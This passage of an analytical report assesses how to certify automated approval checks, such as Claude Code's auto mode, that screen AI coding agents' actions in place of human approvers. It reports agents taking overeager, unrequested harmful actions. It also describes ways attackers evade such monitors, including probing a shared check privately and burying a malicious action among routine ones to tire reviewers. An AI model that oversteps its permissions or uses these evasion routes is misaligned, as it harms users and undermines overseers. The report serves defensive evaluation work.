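Comparing reviewers at the same false-alarm rate shows which is better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. To decide how cautious a reviewer should be, the certifier also needs to know what misses and false alarms cost. If a miss costs $10,000 and a false alarm costs $2 of somebody's time, A costs about $370,000 a month and B about $108,000. A would be cheaper only if one miss cost more than about 19,500 false alarms.

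The same arithmetic can compare two settings of a single check. In Anthropic's March test, auto mode's fast filter alone had more false alarms than the full system but fewer misses. On the invented workload, the filter alone would stop about 10 more dangerous actions a month and block about 16,200 more harmless ones. It would be the better setting if one miss were worse than roughly 1,560 false alarms, and at these invented prices a miss is. If dangerous actions were ten times rarer, the break-even point would rise to roughly 15,600 false alarms per miss.

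The disruption from a false alarm varies. According to Anthropic, the agent usually just has to retry once, but repeated blocks bring back the permission prompts, and with them the human approvers the check was supposed to replace. However errors are weighted, the check still needs a separate minimum standard for severe harms.

A certificate can set a margin for each rate and require the check to pass both tests. If a good check has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it will pass both only 64% of the time. To bring that back to about 80%, the certifier should plan for about a 90% chance on each test.

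*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), a British study, used two margins in this way. It replaced one of the two people who read each mammogram with an AI tool, using past images from 45,602 women. A pair of specialists settled disputed cases, and at one of the two centres they also reviewed every case that both readers had flagged for recall. The new arrangement had to come within 5 percentage points of the old one on both the share of cancers caught and the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

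It passed both tests. It caught 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0% for two human readers, and the interval for the difference ran from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better. Both rates look low because the researchers counted cancers found up to 39 months later, many of which the original readers had not detected. It correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 96.5% for the two readers.

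These results are much stronger than the margins required. A 5-point margin would have allowed the false-alarm rate among healthy women to rise from 3.5% to almost 8.5%. The same margin would allow about 10,000 extra blocks a month on the invented workload. The false-alarm margin for an approval check should be a small fraction of a point.

### The tender-evaluation case

The tender-scoring pilot described by Lee and colleagues had no record of correct answers to test against. OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two human reviewers. The team chose not to train it on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with people simply by copying them.

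On 200 synthetic bids, the mixed pairs (a person and the model) had an inconsistency of 2.8%, compared with 3.0% for the human pairs. The pilot therefore met both its claims, that mixed pairs were "no worse than" human pairs and that their inconsistency was below a 5% limit.

Lee and colleagues use the same symbol for the mixed pairs' inconsistency rate (2.8%) and its difference from the human pairs' rate (−0.2 points), which makes the two easy to confuse. If 5% is a limit on the rate, mixed pairs may be inconsistent up to 5% of the time. If it is a non-inferiority margin, they may be inconsistent almost 8% of the time, because the human pairs' rate was 3%.

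They report that the result stayed under the limit with 95% confidence, but give no interval. If 2.8% were the share of bids on which a pair disagreed, the interval would run from about 1.3% to 6.1%, which includes 5%. But 2.8% of 200 is 5.6 bids, which isn't a whole number, so the figure is probably some other kind of average, and its interval could be narrower. If the two figures were shares of separate sets of bids, mixed pairs could be anywhere from 3.5 points more consistent than human pairs to 3.1 points less. That would be weak support for "no worse than", since the human pairs' own figure is only 3%.

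More seriously, consistency may not be evidence of safety at all. High inconsistency is a warning. If two reviewers disagree on 3% of yes-or-no decisions that have a right answer, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 1.5%. But low inconsistency doesn't rule out a high error rate, because both reviewers can make the same mistake.

Suppose two typical approvers review 100 dangerous actions and both miss the same 86, while two experts review the same actions and each miss 5, with no overlap. If either member of a pair can block an action, the approvers let 86 through and the experts let none through. Judging by consistency would still make the approvers look safer, because they never disagree, while the experts disagree on 10 actions.

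Consistency matters more in tendering, where no correct score exists and a bidder's result shouldn't depend on who reads the bid. But a person and a model that both favour long, polished documents would agree and still treat small firms unfairly. Lee and colleagues' figures support the claim that replacing one reviewer with the model made no noticeable difference to how often the pair disagreed. That is narrower than their conclusion that the organisation can safely adopt the AI-based process.

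Someone certifying an automated check rarely has to settle for that kind of evidence, because engineers can usually read the script, trace where the data would go and decide whether the action was dangerous. Warren and colleagues could similarly look up which women later had cancer.

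## Making the comparison fair

A test can have a sensible margin and plenty of cases and still favour one side. The usual problems leave signs that a certifier can look for:

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The cases are too easy | An agent with no check at all does little harm on them | Add harder cases and report each type separately |
| Dangers enter the test only if somebody noticed them | Whoever noticed them scores close to 100% | Include a random sample of actions that nobody flagged |
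| One side has more information | The other side's misses depend on facts it didn't have | Record what each side had, and also test both on the same material |
| People dispute the labels | The verdict changes when the certifier leaves out disputed cases | Write the labelling rules first and report the verdict both ways |
| Some actions never reach the check | The agent took more actions than the test scored | Count every dangerous action, whether or not the check examined it |

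### A reference standard that depends on neither side

A reference standard is independent if its labels don't depend on which people or software are being tested. For agent actions, the standard needs two written rules, one for deciding whether an action is harmful and one for deciding what the user has allowed.

*AgentTrust* (2026) gives an example of the first. Labellers first ask whether someone could undo the action without backups or outside help, and if not, they rate the risk as high. They raise the rating if the action reaches beyond the project folder, and again if it touches passwords or keys. They always label sending a password out as a block. Anyone who applies these steps faithfully should reach the same label, although *AgentTrust* concedes that the steps can't settle every ambiguous case. But labellers never ask what the user wanted, so deleting a colleague's branch gets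 the same label whether or not the user asked for it.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) supplies the second rule. It gives each task a contract that lists what the user does not authorise. If the agent asks for permission during the test, a simulated user answers from the contract and may never authorise more than it allows. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests each of 40 scenarios under four states of permission, so a check that reacts only to how a command looks can't do well.

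The certifier shouldn't use the supplier's own list of forbidden actions as the labels, because the check was probably built to follow that list. At least two engineers should label each case independently, without knowing what the check or the human reviewers decided. When Yan had three people label what 120 software tools could do, their agreement was 0.88 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they worked only from the tools' names and descriptions, so a misleading description would have fooled all three. Engineers can avoid this by running the action on a copy of the system.

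A few disputed cases can reverse a close result. In the paired example, the expert caught 95 of 100 dangerous actions and the check caught 89, and only the expert caught 7 of them. Suppose the labellers can't agree that those 7 were dangerous. If the certifier drops them, the check comes out ahead, with 89 of 93 to the expert's 88. The certificate should report both results, because the certifier can't justify picking one after seeing them.

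### Dangers that somebody had to notice

The results from Anthropic's 1,053 testers show how much the source of the cases matters. The testers and auto mode both caught 137 of the dangerous commands. If a certifier had only part of this data, the catch rates would look very different:

| Commands in the test | Testers' catch rate | Auto mode's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,053 | 14% | 89% |
| Only the 143 that a person refused | 100% | 96% |
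| Only the 937 that auto mode blocked | 15% | 100% |

An organisation that builds its test from actions its approvers have refused gets the middle row, in which distracted people outperform the software. Some of the 52 real overeager actions that Anthropic used in March came from such refusals. Employees had, by definition, caught those actions, so comparing auto mode's 17% miss rate with a human rate on the same set would be unfair.

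A random sample of all actions avoids the problem, but it contains very few dangerous ones. A more efficient design includes every action that approvers refused, the check blocked or an incident report named, then adds a random sample of the rest. If the engineers sample one in 100 of the unflagged actions, each dangerous action they find there counts as 100. The estimate is imprecise, but it accounts for dangerous actions that nobody caught.

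Synthetic cases don't depend on anyone having noticed a danger, but they may be easier than real ones. Auto mode did better on Anthropic's synthetic data thefts than on the real overeager actions, though these were different kinds of danger, so realism may not explain the gap. A better way to test whether synthetic cases are too easy is to run the agent on them with no check. Ji and colleagues did this for AmPermBench, their stress test of auto mode. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely with permissions bypassed and 42 with auto mode on. It did so much harm without a check that a better check could have improved the result considerably.

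### What each side has to go on

Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the contents of files, but an engineer can open them. To find out how much this matters, the labellers can mark, for each danger, whether each side had enough information to recognise it. If the check lacked that information in most of the cases it missed, the supplier should try giving it more information before trying to improve its judgement.

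How the tester presents a command can matter even more. *Ajar* (2026) compares several defences for agents. To get auto mode's verdict on particular commands, the researchers had to instruct Claude Code's agent to propose them. Auto mode blocked some of the commands when this instruction was in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before a conversation, but allowed all of them when it was in the user's message. One would expect this from a classifier that treats the user's words as permission. Engineers who saw the same commands without any conversation would be answering a different question.

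The agent also declined to issue some of the commands, so auto mode never checked them and *Ajar* scores it on fewer cases than the other checks. If the agent declined the most alarming ones, auto mode was left with the harder cases. A fair comparison uses only the cases that every check received and states how many were excluded.

When a check receives a case but fails to answer, the certifier should keep the case in the total and score it by what the software would then do. *Same Operation, Different Permission* kept all 160 inputs in one system's total, although the system gave an invalid answer on 67 of them. Leaving those out would have removed 42% of its test. Current versions of Claude Code block the action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict, so a failure would count as a catch on a dangerous action and a false alarm on a harmless one.

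### Actions the check never examines

Auto mode missed 115 dangerous actions in AmPermBench. The classifier never examined 51 of them (44%), because they were edits to files inside the project folder.

Closing this gap would have helped less than you might expect from the 44%, because the classifier's judgement was the bigger problem. If the classifier had examined the 51 edits and missed 70.3% of them, the same rate as for the dangerous actions it did examine, it would have caught about 15, and the overall miss rate would have fallen from 81% to about 70%.

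The gap also depends heavily on how Ji and colleagues built the test. Forty-nine of the 51 edits came from one type of task, deleting old stored files. The project folder held a list of those files, and editing the list counted as deleting them. In many real systems, editing a local list wouldn't delete anything from cloud storage. But some teams control live infrastructure through files in the project folder, and for them the gap could be serious.

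Some of the labels are also wrong, even though the rule behind them is mechanical. The rule authorises only targets that match the user's ticket number, name and environment. Claude Opus, a language model, applied it to each action, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would change the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. However, in the published records, the model labelled at least seven edits safe that apparently cancelled jobs the agent should have left alone, but labelled the log entries recording the same cancellations dangerous. Correcting the seven would raise the miss rate only to 82% and the unexamined share of misses to 48%, so the main findings hold. But the errors follow a pattern, and a certifier who finds one should look for more of the same type instead of assuming that they cancel out.

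Ji and colleagues tested auto mode as it worked in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The classifier also ran on Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it in March. By late November, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, the classifier ran on Sonnet 5 by default. Its rules now block commands that would reach other users' jobs on a shared cluster, as well as the deletion of resources holding data or state if the agent didn't create them in that session and the user didn't name them. Both kinds of action resemble the mistakes in AmPermBench, so the 70.3% figure may be well out of date. Edits in the project folder still skip the classifier, except in a list of protected locations, so that part of the gap remains.

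People who use Claude Code's manual mode get a prompt before most file edits. A test that covers only the actions reaching the classifier therefore leaves out reviews that an organisation gives up when it switches to the automated check. Suppose 100 dangerous actions a month reach the example's check and another 20 bypass it. The check still stops 89, but its catch rate falls to 74%. The approvers' catch rate should cover the same 120 actions.

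The certifier can't rely on the check's own log to find such actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that accepts a test run only if the testers have logged every channel through which the agent could overstep, since nobody can score an unlogged action. The certifier can also compare files, databases and network records from before and after a session, then trace each change to the action that caused it.

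### Meta's automatic code approvals

Comparing real records of automated and human review can mislead even with hundreds of thousands of cases. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without a human reviewer. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them at one third the rate.

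RADAR accepts only low-risk changes, so those figures are less impressive than they would be if both groups had started with similar changes. It excludes changes to sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting. A model trained on past incidents scores the risk of the remaining changes, and only those below a set level continue. A language model then reads each change and approves it only if everything in it belongs to a safe category, such as formatting or removing unused code, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Some kinds of automated change qualify only after 60 days without an incident. Simple mechanical edits can skip the later steps because engineers approve the method in advance. Changes that fail go to people, so the human group contains most of the dangerous ones.

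An earlier Meta study, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), suggests how large a gap selection alone can produce. A version of the risk score put 84.6% of severe incidents in the riskier half of changes, about 5.5 times as many as in the safer half, even though the score had not affected how anyone reviewed them. RADAR's other filters would have to supply another factor of nine to produce a fiftyfold gap, which seems plausible because changes such as reformatting a file rarely bring down a service.

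The one-fiftieth figure may also be somewhat too favorable to RADAR, because it counts incidents per change reviewed and RADAR released only 62% of those changes. If the incident count leaves out changes that people approved later, the figure per released change is about one thirty-first.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody assigned changes to RADAR at random and that the incident comparison isn't a causal estimate. They still conclude that automation like this can relieve reviewers "without compromising production safety", which goes further than the evidence. They have shown that changes passing all these filters cause incidents less often than other changes. That may be reason enough to use RADAR, but it doesn't show that RADAR reviews code at least as well as people do.

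One footnote comes closer to answering the right question. According to the footnote, experts examined all the incidents, and its wording seems to mean they judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, Meta lost little by going without human review of those changes. But the experts already knew what had gone wrong when they guessed what a colleague would have done.

To isolate the effect of review, Meta could randomly assign half of the changes that RADAR would approve to human reviewers, release the other half on RADAR's approval, and compare incidents across all the changes in each group. If one eligible change in 10,000 caused an incident under human review, detecting a doubling of that rate would take roughly 235,000 changes per group. That is about a month's worth at RADAR's peak volume, but people would have to review half of them, which is the work RADAR was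 meant to save.

Meta may already have the data for an easier comparison. It once raised RADAR's risk limit so that the safest 50% of changes qualified instead of the safest 25%. People reviewed the changes between those two limits before the increase, and RADAR could review them afterwards. Comparing incident rates for only these changes, before and after, would remove most of the difference in risk. Adams and colleagues report only overall rates, which they say remained good.

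Another option is shadow mode, in which the software records what it would have decided while the existing process stays in charge. Amazon's Prime Video stops all code releases during live events, although only about 5% of changes have caused incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model that flagged 78.8% of the risky changes in past data, and the team plans to run it in shadow mode next. Shadow mode tests the software and the existing process on the same cases without adding risk. But if people reject a change, nobody finds out whether it would have caused an incident, so engineers have to label those cases by hand.

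### Flagged sessions in Claude Code

Anthropic's figures for serious unrequested harm, 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, have much the same problem as RADAR's, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic also drew the sessions only from accounts that let it use their data. Several differences between the groups could have affected the result:

| Difference | Likely effect on the comparison |
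|---|---|
| Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so manual sessions may include more work on live systems | Makes auto mode look safer |
| Auto mode sessions tend to run longer, so each gives the agent more chances to do harm | Makes auto mode look more dangerous |
| The safety systems may flag one mode's sessions more readily | Could favour either |
| The model that graded the sessions may have counted a clicked approval as a request | Makes manual review look safer |

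Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity, but a difference in the kind of work could produce that pattern too. The company didn't publish the number of sessions or say whether people had checked the model's grades.

Anthropic presumably knows how often its safety systems flag sessions in each mode. Publishing both rates would show whether auto mode's advantage holds across all sessions.

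A company that is about to change its default mode can run a much better comparison by first switching a randomly chosen half of its accounts, then grading a random sample of all sessions from both halves. Each account is counted in its assigned group even if its user changes the mode back, because otherwise users would again be choosing their own groups. The graders shouldn't know which group a session came from.

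### Why attackers need a separate test

An average catch rate is measured on a fixed set of cases, but attackers choose which attacks to try. Suppose a check misses 11% of a certain kind of attack. An attacker with a copy of the software can test variations in private, and has a 90% chance of finding one that works within 20 independent attempts. If 1,000 organisations use the same check, that attack may then succeed at nearly all of them.

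Human reviewers vary, so an attack that fools one may not fool the next. If 1,000 attentive experts each missed 5% of such attacks independently, about 50 would let a given attack through, and the first of the other 950 to notice it could warn everyone else. Among 1,000 typical approvers, about 860 would let it through, but 140 would still refuse it. A shared automated check lacks this variation, but once somebody reports the attack, the supplier can fix the check for everyone.

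Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, ran a two-week trial of auto mode that allowed for some of this. *Red-teaming auto mode* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the trial as a pilot meant to develop the method. According to Anthropic, the testers inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

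On this held-out set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure combines the held-out attacks with the ones Anthropic had worked from. If the held-out set also started at 12%, its miss rate would have fallen to just under 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks that Apollo shared. But the same testers devised both sets, and other attackers may think differently. Anthropic also gave no false-alarm rate for the stronger classifier, which may have caught more attacks partly by blocking more actions overall.

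For its larger evaluation, Trajectory Labs kept Anthropic's 72 scenarios and tried each one ten times per model. Repeating a scenario shows whether an attack works reliably but adds little variety, so the 720 attempts per model are closer to a test of 72 cases.

None of the attempts succeeded in auto mode, but this is mainly because the Claude models themselves resisted the attacks. With permissions bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about 2 in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of what a check can add, since attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.

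Trajectory Labs had also optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so every model in the results faced attacks designed for a different one. This treats the models more evenly, but a real attacker would tailor the attack to the system in use. The attack that Willison reported soon afterwards got past auto mode. To test a check against real attackers, a certifier should give skilled testers the current version and a fixed amount of time, then record whether they find an attack that works repeatedly and how long that takes.

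## Certifying the check in use and renewing the certificate

A certifier tests one version of the check, with one agent, on a fixed set of actions. The organisation then uses the check for months, during which almost everything around it can change. The certificate therefore has to cover the check, the agent it reviews, the people who use them, and what happens after the check blocks an action.

Claude Code is an example of how much a safety check can vary under one product name. Anthropic runs some reviews on its own server and others through separate requests from the user's machine, depending on the software version and the type of session. Since version 2.1.302, users can also choose a different model as the classifier. If a user tells the agent "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes only while that message remains in the conversation. The message can be lost when Claude Code shortens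 a long conversation to save space, so a test that uses only short sessions would miss this failure.

### When the agent does more work

The candidate check misses 11 dangerous actions in 100 and the typical approver misses 86, about 7.8 times as many. The check's monthly advantage therefore disappears if the number of dangerous actions grows about eightfold. The organisation could reach that point by doubling the number of actions and giving the agent work in which each action is four times as likely to be dangerous.

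An automated check encourages such growth because the agent no longer has to wait for anyone. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. If dangerous actions also rose by 25%, the example's check would miss about 14 a month instead of 11, a small increase. But pull requests are a poor measure of exposure, because an agent left running overnight may take many more actions for each one, with nobody there to interrupt it.

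Typical approvers would have missed 688 of 800 dangerous actions, so the check would still be far better per action. But those approvers would probably never have faced 800, because prompts slow the agent down. That protects the organisation, and the catch rate doesn't measure it. The organisation may still decide that the extra work the agent does without prompts is worth the extra misses. The certificate should state the catch rate, the expected misses per month, and the workload that estimate assumes.

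### Users who had switched the prompts off

Before the default changed, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode, so even an imperfect check gives the users of those sessions new protection.

If a quarter of the example's dangerous actions come from such sessions, then without the check the organisation lets through about 90 of every 100 dangerous actions. That falls to 11 if everybody switches to the check, but only to about 33 if the bypass users don't switch.

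The people who most needed a check may not have received one automatically. When Anthropic changed the default in August, users who had already chosen another default got at most a one-time offer to switch. A certifier should count sessions by mode before launch and keep counting afterward, because people will go back to bypass mode if the check blocks too much harmless work. Administrators can also disable that mode.

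### What is left for people to decide

Once the check is running, people see far fewer requests, but the ones they see are harder to judge because the obviously harmless ones are gone. If all 889 of the example's monthly blocks went to a person, one in ten would be dangerous, compared with one in 2,000 before. The experiments on rare targets suggest that this should make people more watchful. But the other nine in ten would be false alarms, so people will also learn that the check is usually wrong when it blocks something.

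Letting people overrule every block could undo nearly all of the benefit. In Anthropic's study, the testers and auto mode both caught the same 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers had been able to release whatever auto mode blocked, only those 137 (13%) would have been stopped, slightly worse than the testers did on their own.

Claude Code's fallback is narrower than that. It goes back to prompting the user only after repeated blocks, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If one in ten of the example's 89 catches reached a typical approver this way, misses would rise from 11 a month to nearly 19. People may well be more careful with a request that follows several blocks, but a certifier would have to measure that.

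In runs with no user present, there is usually nobody to ask about a blocked action. Anthropic explains that the action then doesn't run and the agent carries on working. This is safer than leaving the decision to someone who approves actions without reviewing them, but an agent that keeps trying other routes gets more chances to find one that the check misses.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how many requests a guard should pass to a human reviewer who gets tired. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set capacity, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with every further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the capacity was 25 reviews, referring all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Referring only 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though the guard then allowed some dangerous actions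 by itself.

The reviewers were simulated, so the results depend on people tiring in roughly the simulated way, as Turan makes clear. The 64% figure also doesn't carry over to ordinary work, because two thirds of the test actions needed approval or blocking and almost none do in ordinary work. The more useful result is that attackers could hide one malicious action among routine ones. When the guard referred 88% of routine actions to reviewers, 50 routine actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When the guard referred 26%, the attack kept failing until there were about 100.

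*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies run at Microsoft Research, each with 12 participants. In the first, people supervised an agent that was doing several jobs at once. One job was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, and 10 of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three people noticed.

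The last study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who spotted an error did so about 40 seconds faster with it. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and they were more confident about those mistakes with the new one. The participants were checking answers to questions, not approving dangerous commands, but an organisation still shouldn't count "a developer reviews the work in the morning" as a second safeguard until it has measured what the developer catches.

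### Monitoring before and after launch

The certifier can start by running the check in shadow mode, alongside the existing prompts, for a month. This gives a false-alarm rate on the organisation's own work and a list of disagreements for engineers to examine. Shadow mode can't show how the agent reacts to being blocked, or whether people start giving it bigger jobs. The organisation should therefore switch the check on for a few teams before extending it to everyone.

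After launch, the organisation needs test cases whose answers it knows. Airports use projected threat images for this. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. In the same study, screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic or flawed when the system had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had projected the threat onto a bag. A planted command can likewise look natural in one session and out of place in another.

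Planting cases is easier with software than with people, because people become more alert after seeing a few and a classifier doesn't. But the classifier may read earlier commands in the session, so a case planted in a live session could affect its later decisions, and extra blocks could bring the prompts back. It's better to copy a real session, add the dangerous command to the copy, and send that to the check. The command never runs, and the user's work isn't disturbed. Any people who handle the fallback need planted cases too, though far fewer.

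Planted cases cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, so engineers also have to read a sample of the actions the check allowed. In the example, 11 of 199,111 allowed actions are dangerous. A random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including at least one of them.

With a two-stage check like auto mode, engineers can review the actions that the fast filter flagged and the slower review released, where misses are more common. In Anthropic's March test, roughly 60% of the overeager actions that the full system missed were in this group. If the example's check behaved the same way, its slower review would release about 16,000 actions a month, including 6 or 7 of the check's 11 misses. A sample of 1,000 of those actions would include a dangerous one about a third of the time. Engineers would still need a smaller random sample to find dangers that neither stage flags.

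The organisation should agree in advance what will make it suspend or retest the check. For the example, the list might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the classifier's model or rules | Repeat the certification test before users get the update |
| The agent gets a new model or new tools | Run the check in shadow mode again, because the agent may propose different actions |
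| The check catches fewer than 250 of 300 planted cases in a month | Suspend and retest |
| Monthly actions or estimated prevalence double | Recalculate the expected misses and decide whether they are still tolerable |
| More than 10% of sessions bypass the check | Find out why, and disable bypass mode if necessary |
| Irreversible harm gets through, or someone publishes an attack that works | Suspend the affected actions immediately |

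The third trigger would rarely raise a false alarm. A check that still catches 89% would catch fewer than 250 in less than one month in 500, while one that had slipped to 80% would do so in about nine months in ten.

Suspending the check should mean taking away the agent's access to whatever it could damage, not bringing back the old prompts.

Retesting has to be inexpensive enough to do often, because these products change quickly. When Anthropic published its August comparison with OpenAI's Auto-review, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results. A supplier that reviews actions on its own server may be able to change the check without the customer installing anything, so the contract should require advance notice of changes.

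### Reviewers may lose their skill

The human baseline can also decline. Once software does most of the reviewing, people get less practice, and an expert tested again two years later may catch fewer problems than before.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that when doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

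Critics doubt that lost skill explains the result. The study wasn't randomised, the two groups of patients differed, and Zhou points out that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. He also questions whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues call the study hypothesis-generating, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

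A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients beforehand and 30.0% afterwards. But the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it in their other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Recovery after AI is withdrawn wouldn't help an organisation whose engineers step in only occasionally, because their situation is closer to the Polish doctors'.

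If the example's experts lost a fifth of their performance, as the Polish doctors did, they would catch about 75 dangerous actions instead of 95. The candidate check, which catches 89, would go from 6 behind the experts to 14 ahead without getting any better. So the certifier should keep the original expert result as the standard for renewal, and measure today's experts separately to see whether the fallback still works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. Engineers could practise on recorded actions without seeing the check's verdicts.

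### When each version is nearly as good as the last

A check can get much worse over a series of updates even if every update passes its test, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep. Suppose a check starts out level with the expert, catching 95 of every 100 dangerous actions, and each update has to be no more than 2 percentage points worse than the version before. An update that is really 1 point worse can pass if the test is large enough. After ten such updates, the check catches 85 and misses three times as many dangerous actions as it did at first.

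*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates submitting a series of medical software updates for approval. Each update slightly worsened either sensitivity or specificity and improved the other by half as much. When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended well below their starting values.

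Comparing each update only with the original isn't enough either. In another of their simulations, where versions alternately improved and got worse, that rule did little better than approving everything. It would be especially weak for a check certified against typical approvers, because a version that caught 30 dangerous actions would still beat the approvers' 14, even if the previous version had caught 89. The rules that worked in the simulations required each update to be acceptable compared with all earlier approved versions.

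How often bio-creep happens in practice is less clear. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of eleven drug trials and found that bio-creep was rare as long as each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. At worst, 6% of the chains ended up approving an ineffective drug. When the share of patients who could benefit shrank steadily, the figure rose to 16%. They drew new drugs at random, whereas Feng and colleagues deliberately submitted deteriorating versions, which probably explains much of the difference. The chains that ended up approving an ineffective drug also tended to start with a trial that overestimated the first drug, so a check first certified on easy cases would be a bad reference for its successors.

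Agents' work will change as they get new tools and attackers find new methods. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that earlier safeguards against bio-creep keep errors under control only if the data's distribution stays the same. A renewal test therefore needs the original cases, to show whether the check has got worse, and recent ones, to show whether it can handle current dangers. Experts have to review the recent cases too, because nobody knows whether they would still catch 95% of those. The supplier shouldn't see either set.

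### A model certificate

A certificate should say what was tested, what it was compared with and what would make the result invalid. It should also give the failures. The following text suits the example if the organisation keeps the agent away from customer data and live services, so that only the 70 reversible dangers remain each month:

> This certificate covers version 1.0 of the check, with the rules and agent listed in the annex. It applies to actions whose harm the company bears and can quickly undo. It does not apply if the agent can reach customer data or live services, or reads material from strangers. We tested the check on 100 dangerous actions. It caught 89 (95% confidence interval: 81 to 94), including 65 of the 70 that were reversible. The company's present approvers caught 14 of the 100 in ordinary work, and attentive engineers caught 95. The check therefore catches more than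 the present approvers but does not match attentive engineers, and it falls short of the 98% the company requires for general use. At 200,000 actions a month, the company should expect about 5 reversible dangerous actions to get through and about 800 harmless ones to be blocked. These estimates do not cover sessions that bypass the check. After three blocks in a row, the agent stops until a named engineer has reviewed the request. Other users cannot release a blocked action. This certificate expires after 12 months, or earlier if any event in the annex occurs. A new version must beat the original approvers and come within 2 percentage points of every earlier certified version, on both the original cases and new ones.

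The company can shorten this for customers, but "certified" should never appear without the sentence that names the present approvers.
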